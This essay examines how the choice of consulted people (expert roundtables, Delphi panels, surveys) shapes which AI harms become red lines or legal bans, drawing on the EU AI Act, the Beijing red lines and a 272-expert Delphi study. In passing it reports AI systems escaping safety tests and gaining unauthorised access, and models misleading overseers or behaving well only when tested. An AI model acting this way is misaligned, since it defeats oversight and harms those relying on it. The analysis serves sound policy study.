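# Who Is Consulted and Which AI Harms Are Banned

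## How a harm gets from a list to a ban

The red lines that leading AI scientists have proposed barely overlap with the bans in the European Union's AI Act. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the scientists issued at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, rules out AI that copies itself, seeks power, helps design weapons of mass destruction, mounts damaging cyberattacks or misleads its overseers. The AI Act, also from 2024, bans social scoring, emotion recognition at work and other uses that *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) counts among the Act's red lines.

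The two lists may differ because different people wrote them. If so, the choice of whom to consult settles part of what a society forbids, often before anybody has argued about a ban. But the two groups also had different jobs, so the mismatch alone can't show how much the choice of people matters. The scientists wanted limits that countries could agree on to avert catastrophe, while European legislators were regulating one market and protecting fundamental rights in it. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* separates limits on unacceptable uses, which restrain people, from limits on unacceptable behaviours, which restrain the systems. Most of the scientists' list concerns behaviour, while the European one concerns use.

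Lists like these usually grow out of a harm taxonomy, an ordered list of the kinds of harm AI can cause, which helps its users decide what to measure, limit or forbid. The panel is the group whose judgements go into the list, from 12 people in a room to 5,000 survey respondents. Its composition is the share of its members from each profession, sector, country, gender or affected group. Some entries become red lines, which are limits that AI must never cross, with or without legal force. Fewer become prohibitions, which are binding rules against a use, capability or behaviour of AI.

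### Four choices of people

Turning a list of harms into a ban involves choosing people for four jobs: naming the candidate harms, rating them, setting the line above which a harm counts as intolerable, and writing the rule. The same people sometimes do several of these jobs, which makes the choices easy to miss.

A harm has to be named before it can be rated. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) sorted the risks from 43 published classifications into 23 subdomains. The most comprehensive classification covered 16 subdomains, and the average one covered about a third of them. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of the classifications, fraud and targeted manipulation in 34%, and the welfare of AI systems in 2%.

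Rating how harmful something is and deciding how much of it to allow are different jobs, and Britain once gave them to separate committees when regulating workplace chemicals. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, described the arrangement in 2001 in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. A working group called WATCH assessed the scientific evidence on a substance and decided whether some level of exposure carried minimal risk. If it could not identify such a level, the substance usually went to a committee called ACTS, which recommended a maximum level by weighing health against the cost and effort of reducing exposure. Both groups included employers, employees and scientists.

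For the most capable AI models, companies mostly decide for themselves how much risk is too much. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the British and South Korean governments announced, 16 companies agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a post on the OECD's AI site, notes that Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have published such thresholds. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that regulators should set them through democratically legitimate processes, as in other high-risk industries. It found that no developer had explicitly stated its risk tolerance as probability times severity, and that each company's choice of safeguards instead set one implicitly, in a form most outsiders could not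 interpret.

Lawmakers can add a ban that was missing from the proposal they received. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act that did not ban "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The Council, where national governments sit, added a ban to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the Parliament added an equivalent, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The ban became law, and companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*.

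Standard risk management follows a similar sequence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides it into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. One difference is that the criteria for acceptable risk are set during planning, before anyone has identified or rated any risks. A panel that sets its threshold after seeing the ratings can choose one that fits what it has already decided about a particular harm.

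The European Commission first reviewed the AI Act's bans in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). It collected candidates for the list from member states, 547 consultation responses and 3,791 reported incidents. The Commission's own test required that a practice undermine EU values or fundamental rights and that existing EU law leave a gap. One member state suggested considering AI intended to develop or distribute malware, which is close to the scientists' red line on cyberattacks. The Commission replied that other EU laws seemed to cover the danger, and flagged the issue for monitoring. Only the Parliament and the Council could have changed the list.

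### Ranking a harm and forbidding its cause

Rejecting that suggestion did not require anyone to deny that malware is harmful. A ranking compares harms only with one another, not with the benefits that a ban would also stop. A panel can therefore rank a harm first and still prefer to control, rather than ban, the activity that causes it.

British safety regulators keep the two judgements apart by sorting risks into three zones. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a 1992 HSE document on nuclear power stations defined the zones, and *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* applies them to hazards in general. Risks in the lowest zone are broadly acceptable, meaning that people treat them as trivial in daily life, and the regulator usually asks for nothing more. Risks in the middle zone are tolerable, meaning that people will live with them for some benefit, provided that whoever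 creates the risk keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and reviews it periodically. Risks in the top zone are unacceptable whatever the benefits, and the activity has to change or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. A UK Ministry of Defence leaflet (2013) warns that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable", because a tolerable risk still needs review and further reduction, while an acceptable one can stay as it is.

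An intolerable harm is one so grave or so likely, in the panel's judgement, that nobody may weigh benefits against it. HSE offers guideline figures for the risk of death. The lowest zone ends at a yearly risk of one in a million, and the top zone begins at about one in 1,000 for workers and at one in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". An accident at a major industrial site that could kill 50 people or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year.

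HSE also concedes that the upper limits on risk to individuals "rarely bite". Most industries stay well below them, and public concern often decides the matter before the limits apply. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay. The historic death rate in such activities was low, and Britain normally reserved licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. The government still introduced licences for adventure centres after a public consultation backed them. Electricity carries a risk of death of around one in a million a year and stays legal, partly because it saves far more people than it kills.

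Outright bans were rare in British workplace law, and HSE gives two grounds for them. The first is that no control measure would work reliably in practice. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine in 1967 because it is a potent carcinogen that turns straight from solid to vapour, so employers could hardly contain it. The second is that society refuses the risk even though experts consider the controls adequate. HSE's example is the ban on employing under-18s in certain lead work, where consultation confirmed that people still objected. The second ground makes the choice of panel part of the test, because a regulator can't establish what society refuses by asking toxicologists.

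AI also makes it harder to decide exactly what to forbid, because one model can have thousands of uses. Legislators faced this problem when they banned nudifiers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prohibits the sale of systems intended to make nudified images. It also prohibits systems that foreseeably and reproducibly make them, but only if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A general image generator with good safeguards therefore remains legal, which is how the middle zone works, even though the legislators call the harm sexual violence. Help with weapons of mass destruction is also difficult to ban precisely. The World Economic Forum wants red lines to be clear, obviously unacceptable and universal, but it admits that this one is hard to define clearly because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background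 knowledge.

### Five ways to consult

Those who draw up lists of AI harms have five main methods to choose from.

- An expert roundtable brings invited specialists together to discuss a question and produce a joint text or summary.
- A Delphi study puts the question to experts in several anonymous rounds, and shows them the answers of the round before.
- Public surveys and open consultations collect the views of people at large, from a sample in the case of a survey and from anyone who chooses to answer in the case of a consultation.
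- A citizens' assembly brings together residents whom the organisers draw by lot to mirror a population, and who hear evidence, deliberate and recommend.
- An incident database gathers reports of events in which AI caused harm or nearly did.

Incident databases have no panel in the ordinary sense, but people still select what goes in them. In the AI Incident Database, for instance, contributors submit media reports and volunteer editors review them.

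### Four ways the panel can matter

Panel members differ in what they know. The case against 2-naphthylamine depended on a physical property that most people have never heard of, and a panel without a chemist might have settled for better ventilation. Such differences should shrink when members share information.

They also differ in what they value, and more information may not resolve those differences. Two members can agree on every fact about emotion recognition at work and still disagree on whether an employer should be allowed to use it. HSE says that the boundaries between its zones reflect the "value preferences of stakeholders" as well as practicability, and that one society may tolerate what another finds unacceptable. It knows of no generally agreed way to weigh the death of a child against that of an elderly person, or to account for the special dread of cancer.

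Members also differ in what they stand to gain or lose. A ban on a system that reads employees' faces would hurt the company that sells it and protect the employees. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes leaving risk tolerances to industry alone because appetites for risk vary widely between sectors, institutions and countries. It cites a survey of AI experts in which between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. In practice, interests are hard to tell from values because people seldom describe their own position as self-interest, and an employee who objects to surveillance may be moved by both.

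Finally, members differ in which harms they think to mention. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,863 risks that developers described in their own models' documentation with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and 869 incidents from press reports. Developers wrote mostly about technical limitations, safety and bias. Researchers gave more attention to governance, social impact and human agency, which together account for fewer than 15% of the incidents. Both groups underrepresented malicious use and misinformation, which made up the largest share of incidents. The paper suggests that these harms may depend on human behaviour that is difficult to foresee.

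That is good evidence that different sources yield different lists, and weaker evidence that different people do. A developer documenting one model is asked about that model's limitations and has little reason to discuss fraud in general. The same developer might have produced a different list in a workshop on crime. Many model cards don't list any risks at all. Of 64,116 with a section on risks, 52,983 left the template blank.

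The doubt about the developers also applies more generally. A composition effect is a change in the result caused by who is on the panel, with the question and procedure held fixed. A procedure effect is a change caused by how the organisers ask, inform or count the panel, with the people held fixed. The Commission's consultation, which received 547 responses, gives a small example of how counting matters. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed further prohibitions, and the Commission took everyone who left the question blank to be satisfied with the existing list. Interpreting the blanks differently would have changed the result.

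### An invented panel of engineers and employees

An invented example shows how much a panel's composition alone can affect which harms are banned. Suppose a panel of engineers and employees rates two harms on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers rate help with bioweapons 4.6 on average and emotion recognition at work 2.8. Employees rate them 3.9 and 4.5. The aggregation rule, which combines the individual ratings into one result, bans a harm if the panel's mean rating is at least 4.

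| Share of engineers | Mean, bioweapons help | Mean, emotion recognition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.97 | 4.33 | Ban on emotion recognition only |
| 20% | 4.04 | 4.16 | Ban on both |
| 50% | 4.25 | 3.65 | Ban on bioweapons help only |

Nobody changes a rating anywhere in the table. Let *p* be the share of engineers. The mean for bioweapons help is then 3.9 + 0.7*p*, and the mean for emotion recognition is 4.5 − 1.7*p*. The crossing points follow:

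- Bioweapons help reaches the line when 3.9 + 0.7*p* = 4, so *p* = 0.1/0.7, or about 14.3%.
- Emotion recognition falls to the line when 4.5 − 1.7*p* = 4, so *p* = 0.5/1.7, or about 29.4%.
- The ranking reverses when 3.9 + 0.7*p* = 4.5 − 1.7*p*, so *p* = 0.6/2.4, or 25%.

As the share of engineers rises from 10% to 20%, a new ban appears, though the two harms stay in the same order. At 25% the order flips, but the bans don't change. A study that reports only the ranking can therefore miss a change in what is banned, or report a change that has no legal effect.

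The further apart the groups' ratings of a harm are, the more its mean rating depends on the make-up of the panel. Raising the engineers' share by ten percentage points lowers the mean for emotion recognition by 0.17 but raises the mean for bioweapons help by only 0.07. The make-up of the panel can change whether a harm is banned only if the groups' ratings fall on opposite sides of the threshold for a ban. If the engineers had rated emotion recognition 4.1 instead of 2.8, any mix of the two groups would have banned it.

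Changing how the same people's scores are counted can affect the bans as much as changing who is on the panel. If the two groups in the panel with 10% engineers get equal weight whatever their size, the mean becomes 4.25 for bioweapons help and 3.65 for emotion recognition, so the ban moves from emotion recognition to bioweapons help. If the line for a ban rises from 4 to 4.2, the panel with 20% engineers no longer bans either harm. If each group had a veto, with a mean of 4 needed among engineers and among employees separately, neither harm would be banned at any mixture. The employees' mean for bioweapons help would fall short by a tenth of a point.

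## The case for asking experts: roundtables and Delphi studies

People who favour expert panels see no good reason to give engineers and employees an equal say about bioweapons, as the hypothetical panel did. Most employees know whether they want software to read their faces at work, but very few people know which steps between a chatbot's answer and a working pathogen are hard, or whether an AI system makes them easier.

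### Harms without a precedent

The case for consulting experts is strongest for harms that have never happened. Humanity has never permanently lost control of AI, so there are no past cases to count, and after the first there might be nobody able to write a rule against it. IDAIS, which drew up the Beijing red lines, took the Cold War as a model. It recalled that scientists and governments had coordinated across borders to help avert a nuclear catastrophe, which would have been too severe to learn from by experience.

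*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI site by supporters of red lines, argues that fines and criminal penalties can address some harms afterwards but can't deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of control. It concludes that developers should have to prove in advance that their systems won't cross the red lines. Nuclear plant operators already have to show that the probability of failure is extremely low before they start a reactor.

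Wording the line also takes technical knowledge. If a rule forbids AI to seek power, a careless definition would also outlaw acquiring more computing capacity to finish a harmless job for a user. The post suggests defining power-seeking as something like taking an action that leaves the system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future, or else listing special cases. Self-replication is easier to define because it involves identifiable actions. The post gives the job of drawing such boundaries to "policymakers, regulators, and experts", and doesn't mention the public.

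Mistakes in the list can lead to deaths. Risk managers have limited resources and must choose which risks to address, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues point out in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If a list omits a route to a pandemic, nobody tests for it or builds a safeguard against it. Saeri and colleagues consulted specialists instead of people with a record of accurate forecasts because they thought generalist forecasters lacked the knowledge to distinguish the severity of 24 technical risks.

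The experts also anticipated some of what happened later. In March 2024 the Beijing scientists put autonomous cyberattacks and the deception of overseers on their list. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission were stating that capable AI systems had recently escaped safety tests, exploited security flaws and gained unauthorised access to real systems. A list of past incidents drawn up in 2024 would have been a poor guide to these events. Still, a list of five broad dangers could match many later events, and one match is little evidence of how much the same experts missed.

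### The red lines from Beijing

The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and the Beijing Academy of AI hosted the meeting on 10 and 11 March 2024. It moved fast. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account, the participants spent the first day on technical and governance questions and ended it with a joint statement. On the second day they presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The statement has five red lines:

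- No AI system should copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. This covers exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability.
- No AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
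- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and put the burden of proof on developers. Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" do not specify thresholds, so somebody else has to set them.

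*International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the series' web page, lists 25 signatories of the Beijing statement. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Stuart Russell of Berkeley also signed, as did the governance scholars Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield and the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying. The signatories from industry include the chief executives of two Chinese AI companies, Zhipu AI and RealAI, and ByteDance's head of research. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic signed. The page lists no signatory from a trade union, a consumer group or a civil rights organisation. Six of the 25 came from the organisations that hosted the meeting.

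The mix of Chinese and Western signatories is the most persuasive thing about the list, because it suggests that the five lines don't depend on one country's politics. The statement is much weaker evidence about the harms it leaves out, since the meeting covered only extreme risks. A joint text also gives each participant something like a veto, since anyone who can't accept a line can refuse to sign, and this tends to produce short lists.

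Later dialogues built on the Beijing list. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked for red lines that an international body could verify. In London in 2026, they focused on cyberattacks and biological misuse. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), they warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states have had. That forecast is specific enough for others to check in 2027, while the word "unduly" is too vague to check.

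### The Global Call and its deadline

In September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met, two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched a much larger appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust means of enforcement, by the end of 2026. Over 200 prominent individuals and more than 50 organisations signed at the start, and the totals have since passed 300 and 90. The signatories include 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes, 11 former heads of state and ministers, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the actor Stephen Fry. The campaign invites people "of significant standing or achievement" and reviews each submission, so its individual signatories are eminent, but only some are experts on AI.

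The signatories also didn't endorse a specific list of bans. The campaign gives examples, such as bans on AI that controls nuclear launches, impersonates humans or can't be switched off, but says it does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines. It wants scientists and diplomats to define them together. The signatures therefore show that many prominent people want some red lines, but not which harms they consider intolerable.

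Governments look certain to miss the deadline. The campaign had hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, refine them at a UN dialogue in July, and then open the way to treaty negotiations through a General Assembly resolution or a joint ministerial statement. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) record in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the UN did establish its Global Dialogue on AI Governance and that the summit led to a New Delhi Declaration. But the joint statement that 21 countries and the European Commission issued in September asked for preliminary steps. It called for mandatory testing before release and proposed that UN members consider a new body to convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds, which don't exist yet. Stanciuc reports that neither the United States nor China signed.

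On 24 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The framework would therefore arrive in late 2027 at best. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggested in March that rapid progress might become politically feasible only in a crisis. If that is right, the lists that experts write now could matter a good deal, because governments in a hurry are likely to use whatever text already exists.

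### Seventy-six people behind closed doors

A more detailed attempt to fill in the list took place in London on 4 December 2025, at the annual Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. In one session, 76 invited experts from 16 countries met behind closed doors, under a rule that nobody may attribute a remark to the person who made it. They came from governments, companies, civil society and universities, and included staff of AI safety institutes and of companies that build the most capable models.

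The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* sorts what they discussed into seven domains:

1. large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety
2. loss of control
3. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
4. offensive cyber capabilities
5. autonomous control of critical infrastructure
6. lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation
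7. human rights and justice

An annex to the same report has eight rows because it separates children's safety from manipulation, so even the number of domains depends on who sorts them.

Some of the proposals are far more specific than anything from Beijing. Participants discussed an outright ban on AI systems that update their own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) in real time. Another proposal would keep a system off the market if it makes users form attachments, such as romantic feelings, that threaten the autonomy of a large share of them. A third would bar AI from deciding criminal sentences.

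The experts also explained why their own proposals might fail. A panel without specialists might have listed the same dangers but missed these problems. AI companies already use AI to improve AI, so any limit on self-improvement would set an arbitrary cutoff in a continuous process. A model may behave well under testing and pursue other aims elsewhere, in which case regulators couldn't tell whether it had crossed the line. Requiring a human to approve each military strike doesn't help if the human approves whatever the machine suggests.

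On other points the experts disagreed as any group of citizens might. Some wanted strict bans to protect children, while others worried that broad bans would violate children's freedom of expression or leave them unprepared for a world full of AI. Some trusted UN talks on autonomous weapons, and others doubted them because many of the states involved are not democracies.

The Future Society acknowledges that the red lines "do not represent full consensus among participants" but are ideas that gathered notable support. It doesn't report how many people supported each one. Meeting in private helps officials and company staff speak freely, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out whether a proposal came from most of the participants or from one persuasive group. The Future Society transcribed, anonymised and analysed the discussion itself, with the help of a software platform, while also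 running the Global Call. The session encouraged participants to name risks that should never be permitted, so it was very unlikely to conclude that there are none.

The London list includes most of what the Beijing scientists wanted banned and adds items on surveillance, courts and children, which bring it closer to the European Union's bans. London's panel was broader and included civil society, which plausibly explains the difference. But the Beijing meeting was about catastrophe, while the London session covered anything unacceptable, and that could explain the difference just as well.

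The Global Call for AI Red Lines convened six workshops in five countries, including the London session, and reports that the same six domains came up independently in each: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The workshops were not fully independent, because the same campaign convened them all and its founding text had already named engineered pandemics and the manipulation of children. But the participants evidently did more than repeat the organisers' list, since the text also named mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations, and neither is among the six.

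### What Asilomar left off the agenda

Biologists faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and make people ill. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. Most were molecular biologists, many of whom hoped to do those experiments. Some lawyers, physicians and journalists also came.

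The participants agreed to match the strictness of containment to the estimated danger of each type of experiment, and to postpone a few of the most dangerous ones, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The US National Institutes of Health built on these recommendations in its 1976 guidelines. Supporters of expert meetings have good reason to favor this example, because the scientists took a danger seriously before anyone had been hurt, delayed their own research because of it, and produced rules that regulators could use and later relax.

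The organisers, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, kept the use of the technique to make biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. That left laboratory safety, the subject molecular biologists knew most about. The narrow agenda probably helped the conference finish in a few days, but it also meant that the conference could not call a weapon or an inherited genetic change intolerable, however strongly participants felt about it. When an expert roundtable's conclusions omit a harm, it is worth checking whether the organisers allowed the subject before inferring what the experts thought of it.

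### How a Delphi study works

At a roundtable, a junior researcher may also be reluctant to contradict Geoffrey Hinton, and whoever speaks first can set the direction for everyone. A Delphi study tries to avoid these problems by letting experts answer anonymously, without facing one another.

Saeri and colleagues, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland, ran the largest such exercise described here, with 272 experts and 24 AI risks. They took the risks from the latest version of the AI Risk Repository, the collection of published classifications that Slattery and Saeri began. The study went through three rounds in late 2025:

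1. In September each expert rated the risks in their own field and could add written reasons.
2. In October the experts received charts of everyone's ratings along with the anonymous comments, and could change their answers.
3. In November they saw the results of the second round and could change their answers again.

Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

A Delphi study aims to clear up misunderstandings between experts while preserving their real disagreements. The comments show plenty of both. One expert objected that most toxic content comes from users who ask for it, yet the others treated users as innocent victims. Another asked what counted as harm from a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. The expert wanted to know whether to count all the resulting deaths or only those beyond what would happen with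 the most plausible alternative test. A single-round survey would have averaged the answers without showing that experts might be interpreting harm differently.

Anonymity doesn't remove every influence on experts' answers. The researchers pre-filled the later questionnaires with each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easier to leave an answer unchanged. Language models helped summarise the comments that experts read between rounds. The raw comments were also available, but busy people may well have read only the summary.

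### A scale from negligible to catastrophic

For each risk, each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the five years to 2030: negligible (1), minor (2), substantial (3), severe (4) and catastrophic (5). If an expert assigns 10, 20, 30, 20 and 20 points, the mean severity is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.2, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. A second expert who puts 80 points on "substantial" and 20 on "severe" also has a mean of 3.2, but sees no chance of catastrophe. In Saeri and colleagues' results, typical scores clustered around "substantial", but the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

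Rating 24 risks on a single scale requires comparing very different harms. The researchers described each level in ten areas, from physical harm to privacy and democratic norms. More than a million deaths counts as catastrophic, and so does a financial loss of over $100 billion, which implies $100,000 a death. Two levels down, "substantial" covers 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million, which implies roughly $1 million a casualty. The researchers admit that the descriptions at each level may not be equivalent. They also left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

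One of the 24 risks, AI welfare, didn't fit on the scale. It was on the list because some philosophers and AI researchers worry that AI systems might one day be able to suffer, but none of the ten areas of harm allowed for an AI system as the victim. The researchers told the experts to use the column on human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate, which the experts found difficult. AI welfare received low ratings, but Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant. The scale had no place for harm to animals either. Choosing different experts would not have solved this, because the questionnaire limited whose suffering they could rate.

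### The five most severe risks

The experts gave their ratings under two scenarios. In the first, "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do and add no new safeguards against AI risks. These five risks had the highest mean severity in that scenario:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Experts claiming the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
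| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 |

Only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth, so the order within the five means very little. Two of the entries also overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use of AI to do damage, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or the system's own aims. AI that helps somebody make a bioweapon could belong to either.

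Competitive dynamics refers to companies and states releasing unsafe systems because they are racing one another. Power centralisation refers to the owners of powerful AI gaining wealth and influence at everyone else's expense. Neither appears among the Beijing red lines or the seven London domains, even though all three panels consisted largely of people who work on AI. The roundtable participants were probably looking for things to forbid, and it's hard to say what a ban on competitive dynamics would cover, whereas a government can ban systems that copy themselves.

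In all, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures as if the risks were independent, which at 10% each would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9^18). They did not ask about the combined probability, and a world with one of these catastrophes is probably more likely to have others.

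The second scenario assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective safeguards. Every risk became less severe, but five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. Competitive dynamics fell from 17% to 7%. The researchers deliberately described the safeguards briefly, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

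### Who the 272 were

Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI risk or governance. Saeri and colleagues emailed people in their own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached their professional networks and posted an online form where anyone qualified could volunteer. They could track responses only for the first two routes, through which they invited 826 people, 163 of whom completed the survey. They couldn't calculate a response rate for volunteers because they didn't know how many people saw the form. They acknowledge that volunteers may worry more about AI than experts in general.

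Many participants didn't say where they were from or who employed them. The regional shares come from 211 people and the employers from 227.

| Region | Experts | Share | Employer | Experts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 91 | 43.1% | University | 102 | 44.9% |
| Europe | 76 | 36.0% | Other research organisation | 54 | 23.8% |
| Asia | 17 | 8.1% | Other company | 30 | 13.2% |
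| Oceania | 15 | 7.1% | Other organisation | 20 | 8.8% |
| Middle East | 6 | 2.8% | Government | 12 | 5.3% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3 | 1.4% | Frontier AI company | 9 | 4.0% |
| Africa | 2 | 0.9% | | | |
| Other | 1 | 0.5% | | | |

Two people can't represent the views of African experts, and statistical weighting wouldn't fix that. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's population, so weighting the panel by population would count each of the two about 20 times. The researchers suggest better sampling in future studies. About 68% of the panel were men, which they describe as common in AI, where some surveys have had 90% male respondents.

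Only nine people came from frontier companies, which build the most capable models, so the industry is unlikely to have steered the result. But it also means the panel had few people who know things about unreleased models that professors don't, and the argument for expert panels is that such knowledge matters. More than two-thirds of those who named an employer worked at universities or other research organisations, which would tilt the ratings if professions rank harms differently.

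Most regions had too few people for a comparison, so the study provides little evidence about whether the regional mix of participants affected the ratings. This doesn't show that the ratings are wrong. But the total of 272 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a larger sample from the same circles makes the average steadier without making it more representative.

### A different panel for each risk

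For severity, each of the study's 272 experts rated only the risks in fields they claimed to know. In effect, the study had 24 overlapping panels, one for each risk, ranging from 34 experts for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

Asking experts about their own fields follows from the case for experts, since there's little point in asking a bioweapons specialist about the energy use of data centres. But people often choose a field because it worries them, and Saeri and colleagues recognise that experts may be more concerned about their own area. If every field overrated its own risk by the same amount, the probabilities would be too high but the ranking would still be right. The ranking would also be wrong if some fields attract more worried people than others. The estimate for environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% despite safeguards, came from the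 smallest panel.

One question went to all the experts, who saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the experts had each chosen three at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. Nearly three-quarters of them left out even the top risk, and the researchers describe the result as dispersion rather than consensus.

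Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting them in a medical emergency, came 20th by severity and 8th among the top concerns. The gap may reflect who answered, since the 111 people who claimed expertise in overreliance rated its severity, while the whole panel chose the top concerns. It may also reflect the different questions they answered. An expert might consider a million deaths from overreliance very unlikely and still name it as a top concern because it already affects so many users. The researchers suggest that risks outside one's own field may stand out more, or that the experts may have cared about something the severity scale didn't capture.

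Separating the two would require holding one of them fixed. The whole panel could rate the severity of overreliance, or someone could compare the 111 specialists' top concerns with everyone else's. The data are public, so the second comparison may not need a new survey. Until then, the jump from 20th to 8th shows that a ranking of AI harms can change a great deal within one study, but not that the choice of people caused the change.

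### From a probability to "intolerable"

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a plain-language summary of the study, says that most established risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". That is about 2.1% a year, or one in 48. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets a limit about a hundred times stricter, one in 5,000 a year, for an industrial accident that could kill 50 people. The comparison is rough, since HSE's limit applies to a single site and "catastrophic" in the Delphi study can mean a purely financial loss. But even if the experts overstated the risk tenfold, the true risk would still be about ten times the British limit.

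The panel's estimates may be too high, since Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a good record do. Estimates from forecasting tournaments range from 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but for an event with around 800 million deaths instead of the panel's one million. On forecasting platforms, estimates for more comparable events were broadly within a factor of ten of the panel's. There is no historical record to check the estimates against for misalignment or the concentration of power, which is also why the researchers turned to experts.

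The word "intolerable", however, came from the researchers. The panel estimated how likely and how severe the harms were, who was exposed to them and who should deal with them. The researchers did not ask the experts what level of risk society should accept, which uses of AI to prohibit, or what a prohibition would cost. Saeri and colleagues list the lack of data on costs and remedies among the study's limits, and point out that a catastrophic risk with no remedy may call for a different response, such as a moratorium, than a moderate risk that is easy to fix. The experts judged AI users and people affected by AI decisions to be the most vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 risks, but being affected did not qualify a person for the panel.

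## The case for asking everyone: opinion surveys and open consultations

Critics of expert panels think it is a mistake to leave out the people most exposed to AI's harms. An engineer can estimate how often a system that screens benefit claims will wrongly flag someone for fraud, but knowing how the system works doesn't help anyone decide how many false accusations are acceptable. Claimants have to live with those accusations, and on this view, the people who bear a risk should say whether it is acceptable. Britain accepted part of this argument when it barred under-18s from certain lead work because the public objected.

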